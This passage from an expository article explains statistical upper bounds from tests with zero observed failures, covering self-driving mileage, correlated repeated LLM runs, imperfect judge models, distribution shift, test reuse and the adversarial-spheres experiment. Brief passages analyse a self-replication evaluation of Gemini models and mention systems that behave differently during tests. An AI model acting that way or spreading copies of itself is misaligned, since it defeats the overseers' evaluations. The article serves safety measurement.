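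Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Repairs bring smaller gains over time because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

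Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day but engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure is about 1.3 years of testing. This exception matters for classifiers, which can often process stored inputs much faster than they arrive in use. But a tester must also check whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the simulator and the procedure that checks the answers then become the main limit. How low a failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed limits, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, that other writers have attributed to them.

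### Driving without a fatality

Self-driving cars make the arithmetic concrete. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, took the American rate for human drivers in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher rate, a fleet would have to drive

ln 20/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If some fatalities occurred and the aim was to estimate a rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

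Less severe events are much easier to study. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than that.

By 2020, the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Even with no fatalities, that distance gives an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Annual mileage was rising, and the same calculation for 100 million fatality-free miles would give a bound of 3 deaths per 100 million miles.

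Zhao and colleagues argue that other evidence can reduce the required mileage. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a limited belief rather than a complete prior. For example, the assessor might be 90% confident that the cars have met an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least reassuring answer. After a fatality-free test, this worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the human rate, where dangerous cars are hardest to detect.

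With that belief, 69 million fatality-free miles give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in that goal, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million. It rises because the road test has to multiply the odds by 171 to move them from 1 to 9 (10% confidence) to 19 to 1 (95%), but by only 2.1 if they start at 9 to 1 (90%).

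The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods and that stops the car when the main software fails. Littlewood and Strigini were less hopeful about such arguments in 1993. Suppose a company's development method has produced ten very reliable products in ten attempts. The rule of succession gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. They concluded that combining this kind of record with a clean test helps, but not dramatically. The two positions are compatible, because Zhao and colleagues describe what strong prior evidence would be worth, while Littlewood and Strigini doubt that engineers of complex software usually have it.

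A software update again weakens the evidence from past driving. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If assessors are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more miles. If they are only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. This is more than the old version needed, because the assessors had a strong belief about the old version's safety, but for the new version they have only their confidence in the comparison.

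Later work uses the same method to plan gradual releases. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company first deploys a few cars and adds more as safe operation accumulates. Their own results show that, once failures occur, even an assessor who tries to use the records cautiously can become dangerously optimistic if those records don't distinguish false alarms from missed hazards.

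### Campaigns of many attempts

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of B attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ. If p is 0.3%, the upper bound from 1,000 trials with no errors, the attacker's chance of success reaches 50% after 231 attempts and 95% after 1,000.

Attackers often learn from their failures, which means their attempts are not separate trials. Kaur argues that an expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last result, has run one trial, which Kaur calls a campaign. How much a failed campaign reveals depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against unsafe and safe systems. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failure shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 9. If it succeeds against 90% and 85%, five independent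 failures together shift them by a factor of less than 8, so a high success rate alone does not make an attack a good test. These rates are illustrations, and testers rarely know the real ones.

Tasks with several steps add another complication, because a failure may or may not destroy earlier progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a test that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Two early Gemini models from Google attempted a task with four milestones, as part of research on whether an AI could spread copies of itself. The testers started each model ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and all 40 runs failed.

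Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts a model could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Find the success rates that are still compatible with the record. If all four milestones have the same rate, p, the 40 failures have probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. This equals 2.5% when p is 8.8%.
2. Suppose every failure sends the model back to the start. It must then pass all four milestones in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. A run of four successes can begin at any of B − 3 points in B attempts, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.
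3. Suppose instead that the model keeps every milestone it has passed. It then needs any four successes among its attempts. The chance of this is 0.8% with ten attempts and more than 1% with eleven.

The same record therefore supports a limit of 169 attempts under one rule and 10 under the other. A computer-assisted calculation, which also covers unequal success rates, raises the first limit to 185. An "attempt" is one try at one milestone, so a model that passes two milestones and fails the third has made three attempts.

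Both limits assume that the model's chance of passing a milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. We can't check this assumption with the 40 runs. If a hidden condition made every attempt succeed in 8.8% of campaigns and fail in the rest, the model would complete all four milestones in those 8.8%, using only four attempts in each.

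## Conditions under which the bound fails

The 3/n bound is valid if the results are independent, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, the scoring is correct, and nobody used the test to choose the classifier. If one of these conditions fails, the bound can be too low by a third or by a factor of a hundred. Corrections exist for most cases, but they require information beyond the count of zero errors.

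### Repeated runs of the same prompt

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Testers therefore often run each prompt many times. If they run 100 prompts 30 times each and see no failures, the 95% upper bound with n = 3,000 is 0.1%. But if each prompt either always or never causes a failure, 29 of its 30 runs add no information. The test then amounts to 100 trials, and the bound is 3%.

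Most real cases fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if two runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if runs of the same prompt always agree. With m runs of each prompt, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it from the variance of a count. If each run fails with probability p, one run has a variance of p(1 − p), and each ordered pair of runs of the same prompt adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). There are m(m − 1) such pairs, so the total variance is mp(1 − p)[1 +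 (m − 1)ρ], compared with mp(1 − p) for independent runs.

For 100 prompts with 30 clean runs each, the 95% bounds are:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Bound from effective sample | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 0.39% | 0.22% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 111 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

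Using n_eff in the formula for zero failures is only a rough approximation, because the design effect describes the spread of a count. The last column instead uses the beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends. In this model, each prompt has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the model is used to calculate the probability that every run has no failures. Its bounds are lower because a prompt with a moderate failure rate would probably have failed at least once in 30 runs. They hold only if the failure rates follow a beta distribution.

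Testers can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because all its results are the same. They have to take ρ from a similar test that did have failures, or avoid needing it by counting each prompt as one trial, which fails if any of its runs fails. If 100 randomly chosen prompts are each run 30 times without a failure, then at 95% confidence at most about 3% of prompts fail within 30 runs, and the failure rate of a single run can't be higher than that.

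Measurements on language models suggest that ρ is often large. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires models to combine facts from several documents. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, ρ was only 0.26, but with 20 runs per prompt, 2,400 responses were equivalent to just 407 independent ones.

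Tests with harmful requests show the same clustering. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 of them to four small open models under 20 different sampling settings. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same verdict (refusal, partial help or full help) all 20 times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran about 225 prompts three times each on four models, at a setting that removes most of the randomness. One model failed in 31.9% of its responses, yet about two-thirds of its prompts had no failures. That share would have been only 32% if the runs had been independent, and 68% if every prompt had either always failed or never failed.

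Extra runs are still useful for finding prompts that fail occasionally. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. They ran each prompt 5 times, then 150 times in a separate test. The overall failure rate hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the prompts with no failures in the short test, 16% failed at least once in the longer one. They also trained a program on the short test to predict which of these clean prompts would fail later. The 10% it ranked as riskiest contained 25% of those that later failed. A tester can use such a ranking to find failures, but the failure rate among prompts chosen this way is not an estimate of the overall rate.

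Different prompts can also be dependent. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machine maintenance, generates an average of 45 questions from each rule. Questions from the same rule correlate at about 0.9, which reduces thousands of questions to an effective sample size of about 130. For a model that scores 75%, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

Whether the bound holds depends on which failure rate the testers want to know. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise from a model's varying answers from the noise from the choice of questions. Running the same questions again reduces only the first. That is enough when the testers care only about those questions, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions. If the 100 prompts were the only ones ever used, in equal proportions, the bound of 0.1% would hold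 for their average failure rate. This would be true even if the prompts had very different failure rates, because for a given average, a test with no failures is most likely when all the rates are equal.

### Inputs from a different distribution

Suppose that 0.1% of the zoo's pictures are taken at night. The zoo then installs infrared cameras, and night pictures become 10% of the total. The panda classifier is wrong only on night pictures, and on all of them, so its true error rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. A test of 1,000 pictures drawn before the cameras were installed has a 37% chance of containing no night pictures. In that case the developers would report a bound of 0.3%, which is correct for the distribution they sampled but 33 times lower than the new error rate.

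A larger test makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the classifier gets only one in five night pictures wrong, a test of 10,000 pictures still has a 13.5% chance of showing no errors. The bound is then 0.03%, even though the error rate in use is 2%.

The testers can correct the bound if they know how far the two distributions differ. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most w times the error rate on the test distribution, so the bound on the error rate in use is 3w/n. Here w is 100, so the bound after 1,000 pictures with no errors is 30%. Testing the night pictures separately requires far fewer pictures. If the classifier classifies 300 of them with no errors, its error rate at night is at most 1%, which adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate in use.

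Both corrections require someone to know about the night pictures. Without any limit on how the distribution can change, no number of clean inputs gives a bound, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Beyond Perturbations*. If a classifier makes even one error, a new distribution can consist almost entirely of that input. A spammer who finds one picture that gets past a filter can send it a million times. It can also happen without an adversary, as when a new disease such as COVID-19 fills hospitals with similar lung scans that a classifier trained before 2019 has never seen. (Deliberate search for errors near ordinary inputs raises a separate question, about distance.)

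Goldwasser and colleagues offer a partial remedy by letting the classifier decline to answer. Their algorithm compares the training examples with a batch of new, unlabelled inputs and rejects the new inputs on which plausible alternative classifiers disagree with the chosen one. For some families of classifiers, they prove that it makes few errors on the new inputs, whatever their distribution, and rejects few inputs from the training distribution. It may reject nearly all the new inputs if they are very different from the training examples. The proof assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same.

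Safety tests of language models often use prompts that differ from those in ordinary use. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the harmful requests over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This doesn't show how closely the harmful requests resemble what real attackers write, because no large public collection of real attacks exists. The bound does not apply to a system that behaves differently during tests, because the test then samples behaviour that users will not meet.

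Even a careful attempt to reproduce a distribution can fail. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes an attempt to build a second test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. The new set was built by following the original procedure closely, but accuracy on it was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. Accuracy was also 3 to 15 points lower on a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

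Later researchers attributed much of the ImageNet drop to other causes. Engstrom and colleagues argued that a statistical bias in how the new photographs were selected explained all but 3.6 points. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, pointed out that many photographs show several objects, while standard scoring counts only one label as correct. They retested 315 classifiers and found drops of 6 to 14 points with standard scoring. When they accepted any valid label, the drops were 0 to 11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than one point.

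They explain the drop by the share of photographs with more than one valid label, which is 48% in the new set and 16% in the old. But those two figures come from different labelling projects. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, have since relabelled the original test photographs and found more than one valid label on 33% of them. If the new set was labelled more generously, counting any of its labels as correct would raise scores there and make the drop look smaller than it is. The drop in the standard score is well established, since all 315 classifiers show it, but how much of it reflects worse recognition remains open. Even a drop of 3.6 points would be 120 times the 0.03% bound from a test of 10,000 photographs with no errors.

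### Missed failures and wrong labels

Long tests need automatic scoring. For language models, the scorer is often a second model, called a judge, which reads each response and marks the failures. If the judge catches a fraction s of failures, the chance that a response is a failure and gets a mark is sp. A test with no marks therefore puts a bound of 3/n on sp, and so

p ≤ 3/(sn)

If the judge catches only half of the classifier's errors, the bound on the true error rate doubles. False alarms don't invalidate the formula, because they only make a test with no flagged errors less likely.

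Broadwater and Broadwater used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as their judge and checked it against one author's scores for 200 responses. The judge caught 73 of the 96 responses that the author considered failures, so s is about 0.76. If the judge marks none of 1,000 responses as failures, this value of s raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.39%. But 96 failures give only a rough estimate of s. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for s and another 2.5% for the clean test gives s ≥ 0.66 and a bound of about 0.56%.

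The choice of those 200 responses matters even more. The judge marked 45% of them as failures, but only 7.5% of Qwen's responses in the main experiment, so they can't have been a simple random sample. The author found 23 failures among the 110 responses the judge left unmarked. If the same share of Qwen's unmarked responses were failures, the judge caught only about a quarter of Qwen's failures, and its bound would be four times 3/n. A value of s is reliable only if the failures used to measure it resemble those the test might contain. If a judge never detects a certain kind of failure, a clean test gives no bound on that kind.

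In the experiment by Zhang and Martinez, the weakest judge accepted 79% of wrong answers under one set of instructions, which would multiply the bound by 4.7. Asking the judge again is a poor remedy, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Repeated judgments on the balanced set were so correlated that no number of them would have been worth more than two independent ones. Zhang and Martinez also tried to estimate the judges' error rates from the repeated judgments alone. A method that assumed independence gave 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted, and none of the 42 intervals contained the value based on human labels. When they allowed for the correlation, 90% of the intervals on the balanced set contained it.

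Classifier tests usually compare each answer with a stored label, which can be wrong. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the labels on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs are incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Newer test sets that build on ImageNet seem to have even more wrong labels. In the repeat collection of photographs, they estimate that at least 436 of 10,000 labels are wrong. They assume that models are equally accurate on the original and repeat sets, so their estimate can't be used to determine whether the new photographs are harder.

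Wrong labels can hide errors as well as make correct answers count as errors. A classifier trained on similar labels may repeat their mistakes, and the test then counts its wrong answers as correct. About 4,150 ImageNet photographs show an object from one of the classes but have the wrong original label. The accuracy figures that Volkov and colleagues report imply that EVA-02, a strong image classifier, gave the same wrong label to at least about a third of these. Reviewing a classifier's apparent errors doesn't reveal such cases, because the classifier and the label agree. A classifier that made no errors by ImageNet's original labels would be wrong on about 12% of the photographs.

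### Choosing a classifier with the test

The bound assumes that the developers had settled on a classifier before the test. Suppose instead that they test k classifiers on the same n inputs and release one that makes no errors. If all k have true error rate p, the chance that at least one passes is at most k times the chance for a single classifier, or k(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a bound of about

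ln(k/α)/n

If developers test 300 classifiers on 10,000 inputs and release one that passes with no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is ln(6,000)/10,000, or 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴. This correction is needed even if the classifiers are all equally bad. If each has an error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and they pass or fail independently, each has a 0.7% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 87%. Without the correction, the developers would then release a classifier with a stated bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is below its true error rate.

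This correction is small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. A million classifiers would raise the bound only to 17 × 10⁻⁴. The formula also holds when the classifiers are similar to one another. Developers can avoid the correction by testing the chosen classifier on 10,000 fresh inputs. If it again makes no errors, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴.

The correction is much larger under adaptive reuse, where developers use each result to design the next classifier. Then k must count every classifier they might have built under any sequence of results. Suppose they learn only whether each new version made fewer errors than the best one so far. After 300 tests, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, each of which could have led to a different final classifier. With k = 2³⁰⁰, the bound for a clean test of 10,000 inputs is 2.1%, or 70 times 3/n. In the extreme case,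 developers could use the scores to work out the correct labels one by one and build a classifier that memorises them, which would make no errors on the test whatever its true error rate.

These are worst cases, and researchers have found little sign of them on ImageNet, despite years of reuse. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* compares classifiers' results on the old test photographs with their results on a new set. The classifiers kept almost exactly the same ranking, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If developers had been fitting their classifiers to the old photographs, recent gains should have shrunk on the new ones.

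Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, found a way to check for the problem without collecting new photographs. It compares two estimates of the same error rate:

1. Compute the ordinary test error.
2. Shift each correctly classified photograph by a few pixels, looking for a shift that makes the classifier wrong. In one case, a shift of five pixels in each direction turned a "scale" into a "toaster".
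3. Give each resulting error a weight of at most 1, to correct for having searched for it. If three equally likely photographs all end up as the same misclassified one, each counts as a third of an error.
4. Add up the weighted errors and divide by the number of photographs.

If the classifier is independent of the test set, the error estimates from the original and slightly shifted photographs both equal the true error rate on average. If developers have fitted the classifier to the original photographs, its test error on them will be too low. It should make more errors on the shifted photographs because they are partly new to it, so a large gap between the two estimates is evidence of overfitting. The method assumes that a slightly shifted photograph has the same label as the original and is about as likely to occur.

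Werpachowski and colleagues applied this method to two well-known designs, VGG16 and ResNet-50. They detected dependence on the training photographs with near certainty and found no dependence on the test photographs. The method could have missed a small amount of overfitting, because it reports a problem only when the gap exceeds what chance could explain.

### What a report of zero failures must state

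A report of "0 failures" needs to state the number of independent trials, how the testers chose the inputs, what counted as a failure, and how reliably the scorer detects one. It should also state how many versions the developers tested, including any that failed.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns written descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for engineering designs, and revises the output until it conforms to the language's rules. All 604 cases eventually conformed. The paper gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate and limits it to cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and four language models. If the 604 cases were 151 prompts given to each of the four models, counting each prompt once would give a bound of about 2%. The bound also covers only conformance to the language's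 rules, which does not guarantee that a design matches what the user asked for.

Kaur reviewed nine public safety reports on leading AI models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't say how many were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response, about 1.2%, but not how often a user would receive one. None of the nine reports gave the correlation between responses.

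A reader can calculate the bound if a report gives full details. Suppose a company reports no failures in 3,000 responses, with 30 responses to each of 100 prompts drawn at random from last month's user requests. It defines a failure as usable instructions for a crime. Its judge caught 76% of known failures of this kind, and it chose the model from ten candidates using the same test. Counting prompts instead of responses and allowing for the ten candidates gives a bound of ln(10/0.05)/100, or 5.3%. If the judge misses either all of a prompt's failures or none of them, dividing by 0.76 raises the bound to about 7%, compared with 0.1% when calculated from the 3,000 responses alone.

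## The concentric-spheres experiment

A test can meet all the conditions for the 3/n bound when a computer generates the inputs from a formula. Gilmer and colleagues generated inputs this way for an artificial task. A network classified 20 million samples correctly, but a search still found inputs that it got wrong. The bound on the network's true error rate is sound because the inputs are independent, the definition of the task determines every label, and anyone can draw more inputs from the same distribution.

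### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Each input is a list of 500 numbers, the coordinates of a point in 500-dimensional space. The point's distance from the origin is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Half of the inputs are at a distance of exactly 1 and half at 1.3, so they lie on two spheres with the same centre. The classifier has to predict which sphere a point is on. Gilmer and colleagues describe the value 1.3 as a bit arbitrary.

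To draw a point, a program takes 500 independent values from a bell curve as coordinates and divides them all by the point's distance from the origin. For the outer sphere, it then multiplies them by 1.3. Every direction is equally likely. One line of code can classify every point correctly by checking whether the sum of its squared coordinates is more than 1.3225, which is 1.15².

The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Since no unit squares its inputs, the network can only approximate the one-line rule, using about 1.5 million weights. Training took a million steps with 50 newly drawn points in each, so the network was trained on 50 million points in total and had no fixed training set to memorise.

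Fifty million training points are still few for a space of this size, and *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the spheres as under-sampled. A new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.24 from the nearest of the 25 million training points there, while two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart. The network therefore can't depend on the training set containing a point similar to the new one.

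The network nevertheless classified 10 million new points from each sphere correctly. The 95% upper bound on its true error rate is 3/20,000,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. For either sphere alone, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁷. The paper describes the error rate as "less than 1 in 10 million", a slightly stronger claim than the test supports. A network with an error rate of 1 in 10 million would make no errors on this test with probability e⁻², or 13.5%, so the claim holds at only about 86% confidence. Raising that to 95% would take 30 million points without an error.

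### Searching along the spheres

Some researchers had suggested that adversarial examples are inputs that the data distribution never produces. To test this idea, Gilmer and colleagues used a form of projected gradient descent that keeps each point on its sphere. Each step raises the probability the network gives to the other sphere, and the projection then rescales the point to its original distance from the origin.

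Because of this projection, the correct label never changes, and the final point is as likely to be drawn from the distribution as any other point on that sphere. This avoids the dispute, common with altered photographs, over whether the alteration changed what the picture shows.

When the attack stopped at the first misclassified point it found, that point was on average 0.18 from the start. This is an upper limit on the true mean distance to the nearest error, d(E), because the attack can miss a closer one. A distance of 0.18 is an angle of about 10 degrees seen from the centre of the inner sphere, while two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41, or 90 degrees, apart. An inner point's nearest error is also closer, on average, than the outer sphere, which is 0.3 away.

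The size of the attack's moves doesn't fully explain why they cause errors. Suppose a random point on the inner sphere is moved 0.18 along the sphere in a random direction. Because the sphere looks the same from every point, the new point is also equally likely to be anywhere on it. So the chance that the move ends in an error equals the true error rate on that sphere, for which the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁷. A tester who makes random moves from known points learns no more than one who draws new points.

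The same contrast appears in pictures of the network's decision boundary. On a flat slice through the space in two random directions, the boundary is almost a perfect circle midway between the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues then ran the attack past the first error until the network's output stopped changing, which gave them the worst errors they could find. On a slice through one of these errors, the boundary is badly warped, and the network confidently classifies some points more than 2 from the origin as belonging to the inner sphere. On a slice through two of them, it misclassifies the entire circle where the slice meets the outer sphere. That circle contains infinitely many errors but has no area, so a random test point would never land exactly on it.

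*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) reports a similar result for spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units had a low test error, and its boundary usually lay between the spheres near random test points. But the boundary as a whole was too complex for a standard type of mathematical argument to explain why networks do well on new data.

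The ReLU network's average loss revealed its errors no better than its error count did. On new points, Gilmer and colleagues measured an average loss below 10⁻⁹, while the mean distance to the nearest error stayed at about 0.18. This low loss does not tighten the bound on the error rate, because a random sample misses rare points with a high loss just as it misses rare errors. A misclassified point has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so a true average below 10⁻⁹ would keep the error rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. But the true average can be much higher than the measured one. If one point in 100 million had a loss of 10, the true average would be at least 10⁻⁷, and a sample of a million points would probably not include such a point.

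### The quadratic network

Nobody can read the error set of a ReLU network from its 1.5 million weights, so Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network. It squares the output of each of its 1,000 hidden units, sums the squares, multiplies the sum by a number w and adds a number b. If the result is positive, it predicts the outer sphere.

However the weights turn out, the boundary of this network has a simple form. The weight matrix stretches the space by factors s₁ to s₅₀₀ along 500 perpendicular directions. If zᵢ is a point's coordinate along the i-th of these directions, the network's output is w·Σsᵢ²zᵢ² + b. Setting this to zero and writing αᵢ for −w·sᵢ²/b gives the boundary:

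Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1

The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that extends 1/√αᵢ from the centre in direction i. The network makes no errors if the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, so it must extend at least 1 and at most R = 1.3 in every direction. Every αᵢ must therefore lie between 1/R² ≈ 0.592 and 1. If any αᵢ is above 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere, and if any is below 0.592, it extends past the outer sphere. In either case, the network misclassifies some points on that sphere.

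Trained on 50 million fresh points, the quadratic network got all 500 coefficients right. This proves something no test could, that its true error rate is zero and no attack can find an error on either sphere. The dataset therefore doesn't force a classifier to have errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, which links any two points that are less than a certain distance apart. A new inner point is typically 1.41 from the inner training points, and a new outer point is typically 1.64 from them, so with a threshold between these values, only inner points link to the inner group. Moving a point slightly changes these distances too little to affect the result. According to that paper, the method makes almost no errors on ordinary or adversarial inputs, even with a modest amount of training data.

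When Gilmer and colleagues instead trained the quadratic network on a fixed set of a million points, it again made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range. They estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

Those are the figures in the final text. The caption of the accompanying histogram and the main text of an earlier version, *Adversarial Spheres*, both give 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹. The caption probably describes an earlier training run. Most of the coefficients are wrong in both cases, and both estimated error rates are far too low for a test of 20 million points to detect, but the two estimates differ by a factor of a billion.

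Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, repeat the smaller figure, 10⁻²⁰, but pair it with a mean distance of 0.18, which belongs to the ReLU network. They study how many times an attacker who can't see the weights must query a classifier for its label. They argue that an attack on a quadratic network needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of dimensions to succeed half as often as the best possible attack. This is a minimum, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred queries would be enough.

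### An exact example with every coefficient wrong

A made-up example shows how a network with so many wrong coefficients can make so few errors. Suppose 250 of its coefficients are 1.05 and the other 250 are 0.55. All 500 are outside the permitted range, and the ellipsoid extends 0.976 from the centre along half of its axes and 1.348 along the others.

For a point on the inner sphere, let u be the sum of the first 250 squared coordinates. The other 250 squares add up to 1 − u, so the network computes

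1.05u + 0.55(1 − u) = 0.55 + 0.5u

The network makes an error when it computes a value above 1, which happens when u is above 0.9. For a random point, u is usually close to 0.5, because the two halves of the coordinates contribute about equally. The errors in the network's coefficients then cancel out, and it computes about 0.8, close to the middle of the permitted range.

The chance of an error can be worked out exactly. The program that draws the points starts with 500 bell-curve values, and u is the first 250 squares' share of the total. Such a share follows a Beta(125, 125) distribution, by a general fact that *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025), a paper on a problem in combinatorics, proves in an appendix. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.032, which puts 0.9 more than 12 standard deviations above the mean. The error rate on the inner sphere is

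P(u > 0.9) = ∫₀.₉¹ u¹²⁴(1 − u)¹²⁴ du / ∫₀¹ u¹²⁴(1 − u)¹²⁴ du ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁷

On the outer sphere, all the squares are 1.69 times as large, and an error requires u to be below 0.083. The chance of that is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The true error rate over both spheres is the average of the two spheres' rates, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁸. If a computer had tested a billion random points every second since the Big Bang, its chance of having found an error would be less than 10⁻³⁰.

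To construct an error deliberately, one can take an inner point with u = 0.5 and multiply its first 250 coordinates by 1.342 and the rest by 0.447. The point stays on the inner sphere, but u rises to 0.9, and any further increase produces an error. The point has moved 0.46, about a third of the distance between two random points.

An attacker who didn't know the coefficients could find the error by following the gradient of the network's sum, which is 2αᵢzᵢ for coordinate i. A step of 0.1 times the gradient multiplies the first 250 coordinates by 1.21 and the others by 1.11. Rescaling returns the point to the sphere but leaves the first group with a larger share of the total. After 13 steps, u has passed 0.9.

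### Estimates far into the tail

The trained network's 500 coefficients don't fall into two neat groups, so its error rate has no equally simple formula. Gilmer and colleagues estimated it with a bell curve. If u₁ to u₅₀₀ are now the bell-curve values from which the program makes an inner point, the network misclassifies the point exactly when

Σ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0

This sum has mean μ = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance σ² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². A sum of many independent terms often follows a bell curve approximately, which suggests an error rate of about 1 − Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve value is below x. (The version of the formula in the paper's main text omits a square root and reverses a sign, but the derivation in its appendix is correct.)

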